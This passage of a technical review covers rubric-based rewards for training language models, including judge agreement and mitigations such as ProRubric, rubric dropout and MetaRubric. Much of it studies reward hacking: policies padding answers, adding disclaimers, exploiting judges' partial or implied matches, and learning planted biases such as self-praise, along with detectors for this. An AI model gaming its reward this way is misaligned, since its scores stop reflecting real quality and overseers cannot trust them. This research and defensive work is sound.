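F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

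| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

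Precision rose by more than 20 points with every reward. But the policy with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then offered to say more about immigration law, and did so accurately and at length.

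Answers often become shorter when training favours precision. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, and its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The reward formula counters this by adding 1 to the denominator, so an answer consisting of one true claim earns only 0.5, while an answer consisting of twenty earns 0.95. This also encourages the model to pad its answers with extra true claims.

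A relevance weight of 0.1 may not be enough to prevent padding. In the example of Mary's biography, adding ten trivial truths raises the first term from 8/11 to 18/21, a gain of 0.13. If the judge no longer approves of the padded answer, the reward falls by only 0.1. VeriScore may not extract some of the trivial claims, and the relevance term did restore the win rate in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, because the precision term outweighed the relevance term.

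Amatya and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gains from five methods of training for factuality, including this one. None brought a substantial improvement when all five were given the same starting model and tests. This is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' result, because the reproduction used a tenth of the training and updated only a small set of added parameters. It is also weak evidence that the reward causes padding, because true but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 percent of biographies by the policy trained with this reward and in up to 46 percent of those by policies trained with other methods.

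FAITH, which trains on questions with brief known answers, produced the clearest case of shortening. Its policy's biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model, yet they had the highest precision of any policy. On general requests, most of its answers contained no claims. The policy's average precision there was 10 percent when those answers were counted as zero and 78 percent when they were left out.

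To penalise omissions, a reward needs a list of what the answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, then rewards the policy for covering those facts and for making true claims. The checklist contains only facts that the original model could already state correctly, so the policy isn't penalised for omitting other facts.

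## Splitting quality into rubric criteria

A checklist of facts can penalise some omissions, but a rubric can also cover aspects of an answer's quality that aren't facts, such as a timely warning or the format the user asked for.

### Who writes the list

The best-known expert rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations. Few developers can afford to hire experts to write rubrics at that scale for training, so a model usually writes them.

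For the dataset that contains the bicarbonate question, Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own and be classed as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The criterion that the first dose should be about 150 mEq restates the reference answer, so a mistake in the reference would also appear in the rubric.

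Another method uses bad answers to write the criteria. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), small models answered each request, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each. In a manual comparison on 50 requests, these checklists won 56 percent of the time, against 38 percent for checklists written from the request alone. The biggest difference was that items in the winning method's checklists more often covered only one thing.

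Studies differ on how much worse model-written rubrics are than human-written ones. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that judges did about 26 points better with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on health questions, model-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics, as long as the model writing them had seen a reference answer. Access to reference answers probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

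Expert material is also an imperfect standard. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found that expert rubrics scored a physician's answer higher than a deliberately degraded one only about 60 percent of the time. The paper cites this as a reason to doubt the physicians' answers, but the rubrics may also have missed the flaws in the degraded ones.

### From marks to a reward

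In the simplest procedure, the judge sees the request, the answer and one criterion. The prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) allows only two replies, PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT. A program then combines the marks:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer does what criterion j describes and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. The table applies the formula to two answers to the bicarbonate question. The first three criteria and their weights come from the dataset, and the fourth is a blunter version of the dataset's pitfall criterion.

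| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: 780 mEq within four hours | Answer B: 150 mEq, no reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends the full amount within four hours | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | (5 − 4) / 14 = 0.07 | 10 / 14 = 0.71 |

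Gunjal and colleagues' instructions allow a pitfall a weight of only −1 or −2. At −1, the dangerous answer would score 0.29.

In training, they reworded pitfalls so that an answer earns points by avoiding the mistake. If the fourth criterion became "does not recommend the full amount" with a weight of +4, answer A would score 5/18, or 0.28, and a blank page would score 4/18, or 0.22. The rewording adds the same number of points to every answer and changes the scale. GRPO removes both effects, so the rewording would make no difference there, but it would with a fixed pass mark.

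A program can check some criteria better than a judge can. The checklist method has a judge score every item from 0 to 100 and averages 25 such scores. Where a model could write a suitable test, the method then averages the result with a program's verdict. Programs can also be wrong. When the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave full marks to a string of fragments in several languages, while the judge using the checklist gave it 0.

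Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving out the formula and instead showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. This produced their best policies, but it makes the rubric much less checkable because nobody can recompute the rating from the marks.

### Gains over a single overall score

The table shows how policies scored on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations after training with different rewards. Each reward was a judge's rating from 1 to 10, and the rewards differed only in the material given to the judge.

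| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best rubric raised scores by 12 points over the plain rating, but a reference answer alone raised them by nearly 8. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the test, so the policies may have partly learned what that model gives credit for. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that avoids this problem, rubric training achieved a relative gain of up to 7 percent over the plain rating.

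The checklist experiment is a cleaner comparison because the same 72-billion-parameter judge scored answers with and without a checklist. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training used the judge's scores to pick the better answer in each pair. On FollowBench, a test of requests with several constraints, the policy satisfied every constraint 71.4 percent of the time before this training. Training on overall scores lowered this to 70.3 percent, and training on checklist scores raised it to 75.3 percent. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, training with an ordinary reward model produced a better policy than training on checklist scores.

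Rubrics can help even when there is an answer key. A policy rewarded only for correct final answers may jump to the right number without deriving it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a Miracle Step in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, then trained a small judge to read the rubric, analyse the solution and give one score from 0 to 10.

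The policy trained with this judge produced 50 Miracle Steps, compared with 175 for the policy trained on final answers. On AIME 2024, it solved 62.6 percent of problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7 percent for the other policy. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed. Of the solutions the judge gave a 10, 17.6 percent still reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. Gemini also supplied the scores that the judge learned from, so the gain may owe as much to a strong teacher as to the rubrics. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an experiment to separate the two would have been too expensive.

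*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that lawyers identified the better of two legal documents more often by comparing them directly than by scoring each with a rubric. The 51 lawyers assessed documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. They preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9 percent of direct comparisons, but their rubric scores put it first only 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. On about three-quarters of the criteria, documents of different quality got the same points. GPT-5.4 also did better with comparisons. But the better documents were usually longer, and a follow-up suggested that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them.

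### How often judges and experts agree

A criterion is narrower than an overall rating, but experts still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements on 34 widely used criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.709.

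Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of the variation in marks. The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better-specified test cases might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat.

Results in other fields are similar. On professional questions in *PRBench* (2025), Cohen's kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and experts and 0.589 between two experts. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) reports 79 percent agreement between its judge and experts, with a kappa of 0.589. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the highest agreement, 89 percent with a kappa of 0.76, but two of its authors did the human marking.

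Newer judges haven't clearly moved past this range. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested five judges in autumn 2026, and the judges matched the physicians' majority on 70 to 80 percent of HealthBench criteria. A better judge can't do much to raise agreement on criteria where the physicians themselves are divided.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short science answers so that the correct marks were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4 percent of the elements missing from the answers and denied it for only 0.1 percent of those present. By contrast, the judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than human experts.

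### Adding up imperfect marks

Small error rates can have large effects once a rule combines many marks. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and an answer must meet them all. If the judge misses 3 percent of the criteria that an answer really meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes with probability

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

So the judge fails nearly half of all perfect answers. At the 0.1 percent error rate Zhu measured, 98 percent would pass. Whether this rule is usable therefore depends on an error rate we can't learn from the rubric.

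An equal-weight sum tolerates such misses, but it also barely penalizes a fatal fault. An answer that meets 19 of 20 criteria and has one fatal fault scores 0.95 if judged without error. With the same 3 percent miss rate, a perfect answer averages 0.97. At that rate, the flawed answer ties or beats the perfect one about 30 percent of the time, even if the judge always catches the fatal fault.

Raising the weight of the fatal criterion to 20 lowers the flawed answer's score to 19/39, or 0.49. But a perfect answer also gets 0.49 if the judge wrongly marks that criterion as failed. Rules that withhold the reward when an essential criterion fails, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), also depend heavily on the judge's marks on a few criteria.

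### Why the checks aren't independent

Independence is a generous assumption about how well a rubric catches bad answers. Suppose an answer fails three criteria and the judge wrongly accepts each with a probability of 10 percent. If the errors are independent, all three faults slip through 0.1 percent of the time. If one misunderstanding causes all three errors, they slip through 10 percent of the time. (Shared errors are kinder to perfect answers. If all the misses in the earlier example fell on the same few answers, 97 percent of perfect answers would pass.)

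Errors on different criteria can easily share a cause. In the bicarbonate rubric, the dose, the justification and the pitfall all concern the same decision, so a judge that misreads the dose may get all three wrong. A confident tone could also affect how the judge grades every line. In Zhu's experiment, errors clustered within answers and by question, and 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

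Asking about each criterion separately should reduce the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences the score on every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch tried asking about the criteria separately and together, and their main findings were the same either way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the halo effect in model and human essay graders but did not settle which group shows more of it.

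Adding different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that Jev, the commercial judge that writes no reasoning, made most confidently. Other judges gave the same wrong mark 96 percent of the time, whereas they would have done so about 50 percent of the time if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones.

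### What the list reveals in advance

An auditor can inspect the criteria and weights before training, but can't see how the judge will read each line.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the answers fixed. The judge changed its mark only 16.8 percent of the time for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. The judge was an old 7-billion-parameter model, and some reversals may not have been exact opposites, in which case an answer could fail both versions. But wording can also affect more recent judges. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean customer-support dialogues, found that agreement fell when a requirement was phrased as a negation. In one case, the judge correctly described the events in the dialogue and then applied the negated rule backwards.

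Rewriting unclear criteria doesn't necessarily fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying criteria without using human labels increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people.

A vague criterion leaves even more to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues tried a generic rubric with the same four criteria for every question, one of which was that the response "is genuinely helpful for their situation". Answer A gives a clear dose and shows its working, so a judge that overlooks the danger of 780 mEq will mark this criterion as met. To grade the criterion correctly, the judge has to weigh everything that matters about the answer, just as it would for an overall rating, but the result is now a yes or no.

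The criterion "Recommends a safe first dose" is narrower, but the judge still has to know which doses are safe. "Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours" puts that knowledge in the rubric, where a physician can dispute it before training. The judge then mainly has to decide whether, say, 200 mEq counts as "about 150". Policies trained with the generic rubric did worse than those trained with rubrics written for each question.

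Many qualities can't be reduced to a checkable detail like "150 mEq". Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of HealthBench's shared criteria. By majority vote, the models classified about 70 percent as requiring a value judgment rather than a check of a fact or procedure.

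## What training against a rubric exploits

When a policy trains against a rubric, its score can rise without its answers getting better. One cause is judge failure, where the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. On the bicarbonate question, for example, the judge might credit an answer for explaining the partial correction when the answer never explains it. Another cause is rubric omission, where the judge marks every criterion correctly but the rubric lacks something that matters. If no criterion on the same question penalised false statements about other drugs, an answer could invent a drug interaction and still earn every point.

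Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies on medical questions and on science questions. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap in the scores had to come from the judging. To look for omissions, they had the panel compare answers without seeing a rubric.

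### Credit for criteria that aren't met

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and checked them against the panel's marks:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40 percent. A criterion that only two panel judges reject doesn't count as rejected, so the estimate is cautious. The table compares this rate with the share of all criteria that each judge wrongly credited before training, according to a majority of the panel.

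| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly credited before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 4.8 | Stayed at 15–21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 5.5 | Stayed at 19–28 |

The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score for it kept rising. On HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, that policy went from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200 and fell back to 27.7, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to it. Exploitation rates for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39 percent and climbed by about 25 points.

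The exploitation rate is much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates, probably because it excludes criteria the policy already met. Some of the rise may have a similar cause. Once a policy meets most of the criteria it can, judging mistakes are the main way left to gain new credit. So a rate of 65 percent applies only to the credit training was adding at that point, and the undeserved share of the whole score is smaller.

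### How judges misread a criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake in a sentence, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here illustrate these kinds using the bicarbonate question.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0 percent).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them. A judge might credit "recommends about 150 mEq at first and explains why" when the answer gives the dose but no reason.
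- **Implied content (34.6 percent).** The answer never states what the criterion requires, and the judge infers it. An answer that says to monitor the patient closely might get credit for warning about overcorrection.
- **Loose matching (29.4 percent).** The answer covers a related topic or idea instead of the required one. An explanation of why the patient needs bicarbonate might pass as an explanation of why the first dose should be small.

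The instructions told the judges to credit a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop them from crediting partial matches. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of different kinds of mistakes were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives a real example of implied content. A patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

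They also tested how much such credit depends on the content. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for it during training. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the judges kept 93.1 and 95.0 percent of the credits. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

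### When exploitation starts

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, because the judge has many biases and the true quality of the answers is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

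training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular output format. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with one feature per run. They say exploitation starts at the step when the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed set thresholds.

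Six of the eight runs reached that point. The odds ratio in the table, calculated from answers in the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
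| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the ordinary score discouraged it and the policy took far longer to exploit it. The ordinary score does not discourage a feature that appears about equally often in good and poor answers. Six runs can only suggest this pattern. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy has to produce a pattern before training can reinforce it.

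Once exploitation started, most features spread quickly. The output format spread much more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

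Knowing the starting step also lets researchers test detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs, and narrows down when it began to rise sharply. The better version of the agent found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three. Every run contained exactly one planted bias, so these results don't measure false alarms or how well the agent would distinguish several biases at once.

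### A warning signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and work out how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

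The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric they follow. If training teaches the policy to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy is mostly learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, the gap should stop closing.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop training.

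But the signal compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric lacks. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which looks like steady improvement, but the panel's comparisons without a rubric gave very different results.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its final answers to 500 questions with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of the questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The table gives the average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

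| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they reward. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

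The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. After training, it met 42.5 percent of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6 percent, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

This evidence is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. They also made more claims altogether, and the share that were false was no higher. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on a rubric with more penalties, which would have tested the explanation directly.

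### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a bad decision. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a safe first dose and 2 points for each of four simple reminders. An answer with a dangerous dose and all four reminders scores 8/13 (0.62), while one with a safe dose and one reminder scores 7/13 (0.54).

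The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the dose and the blood test form one group and the other three reminders form another, the dangerous answer drops to 6/13, or 0.46, while the safe one keeps its 0.54. This rule can also be harsh, since the safe answer would have scored 0 if it had included one of the other reminders instead of the blood test. Before training, a model rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

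The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies on medical questions and gave them two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
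| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

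Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, so the sum does cause part of the harm. But adding a criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised it by 8.2 points with the sum left in place, as one would expect if the rubric had been missing something. The two changes worked better together than either alone. The paper leaves the extra criterion out of its method because it nearly duplicates what the test measures, but the result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation as well as the paper's own.

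None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the original model's level. One reason is that ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can still earn points. The policy trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for the original model and 11,700 for the policy trained on the sum. The sum-trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. ProRubric's policy met both criteria with an answer about half as long.

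Some of these problems can be detected before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording the answer changed it. ProRubric cut the gain from naming an item to 2.2 points, but deleting the most important advice still lowered the reward by only 2.2. Any developer with a rubric and a judge could run this kind of test without training a model.

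The results vary by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little, but ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points. In writing, appropriateness rose even with the weighted sum.

ProRubric needs one extra model call per prompt before training, plus retries when the output is malformed. Its larger drawback is that it makes the reward harder to check. An auditor who could dispute 20 or 30 separate marks now gets a handful of verdicts, each covering a paragraph of requirements. A single overall score for the checklist worked as well as ProRubric in medicine, but it leaves an auditor even less to check. The reward built from separate marks was the easiest to recompute, but it was also the easiest to exploit in these experiments.

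### Whether to trust judges without a rubric

The argument that rubrics omit important qualities relies heavily on language models that judge without a rubric. These models may share blind spots, and their overall judgments are not necessarily more accurate than scores from a careful rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, but only on individual criteria. The panel's members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, close to the level of agreement between human experts on similar tasks. The strong training judge scored just over 80, so this test doesn't show that the panel was better. Some of the 15 to 28 percent exploitation rate under that judge may therefore reflect disagreement between equally good judges. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the fall in the HealthBench score of the policy trained against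 it is further evidence that the exploitation there was real.

The overall preferences have less support, since no experts compared whole answers. The judges' instructions also favoured the original model by requiring that an answer listing many items but getting several wrong score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it builds in a preference about length.

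The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions. The panel had a clear favourite both with and without the rubric on 718 questions, and when judging without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 57 percent of them. The average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared the original models with the policies trained on the weighted sum. In medicine, both preferred the original, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66 percent of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 percent. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original in 1 percent of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90 percent. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but more repetitive, and the judges seem to have disagreed about whether the extra material was worth reading.

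The claim that training made the science answers worse depends on which judge is used. The medical claim is stronger because it rests on criteria that physicians wrote as well as on overall preference. Scores on those criteria dropped from 54.1 to 26.0, though a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65), but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). A blind comparison of whole answers by physicians would be more convincing than any of these measures.

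### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can more easily exploit a criterion that counts at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. It uses the same reduced rubric for all the answers in a GRPO group, so their scores remain comparable.

Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second gains 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88 percent of the time. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition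 and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

Their training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and their reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the reference judge's scores for 8-billion-parameter policies on questions unlike those used in training.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score (%) | Average late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
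| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best scores, but it slowed the decline that followed. By step 600, the science policy had lost 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 22 without it. Dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

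Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. In a rubric about an elbow injury in children, for example, one criterion requires an explanation involving ligament laxity and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops or keeps similar criteria together, so both are dropped about half the time. It raised the reference judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

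The medical gains, however, could be due to chance. Almost every setting had only one training run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, for which two runs with ordinary dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary-dropout runs. The science gains are larger and appeared at all three model sizes.

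Dropout adds little computation, because the judge still marks the full rubric in one call and a program then ignores some of the marks. The reward remains almost as easy to audit, because the program picks the criteria using the prompt's identifier and the step number, so anyone with the code can work out which ones counted. But dropout only addresses judge failures. It can't supply a criterion the rubric is missing, and the experiment couldn't have detected such an omission because the reference judge also marked answers against a rubric.

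### Revising the rubric during training

Another approach is to update the rubric as the policy changes, because a rubric written in advance can miss faults that only appear later in training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this by comparing pairs of answers. The new criteria could cover a missed fault, but only if a person or model detects it.

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric mainly targets judge failures. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that never asks where the patient lives should get nothing for a criterion that requires it, even if the judge is lenient. Periodically, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, and a model rewrites unclear criteria. For example,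 it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must produce scores that agree better with reference judgements on 20 held-out cases, and it must keep the original meaning.

Because the meaning can't change, a requirement missing at the start stays missing. MetaRubric partly guards against omissions by lowering the whole reward when an answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded, or makes unsupported claims. Fan and Yoon didn't measure the effect of the padding penalty separately.

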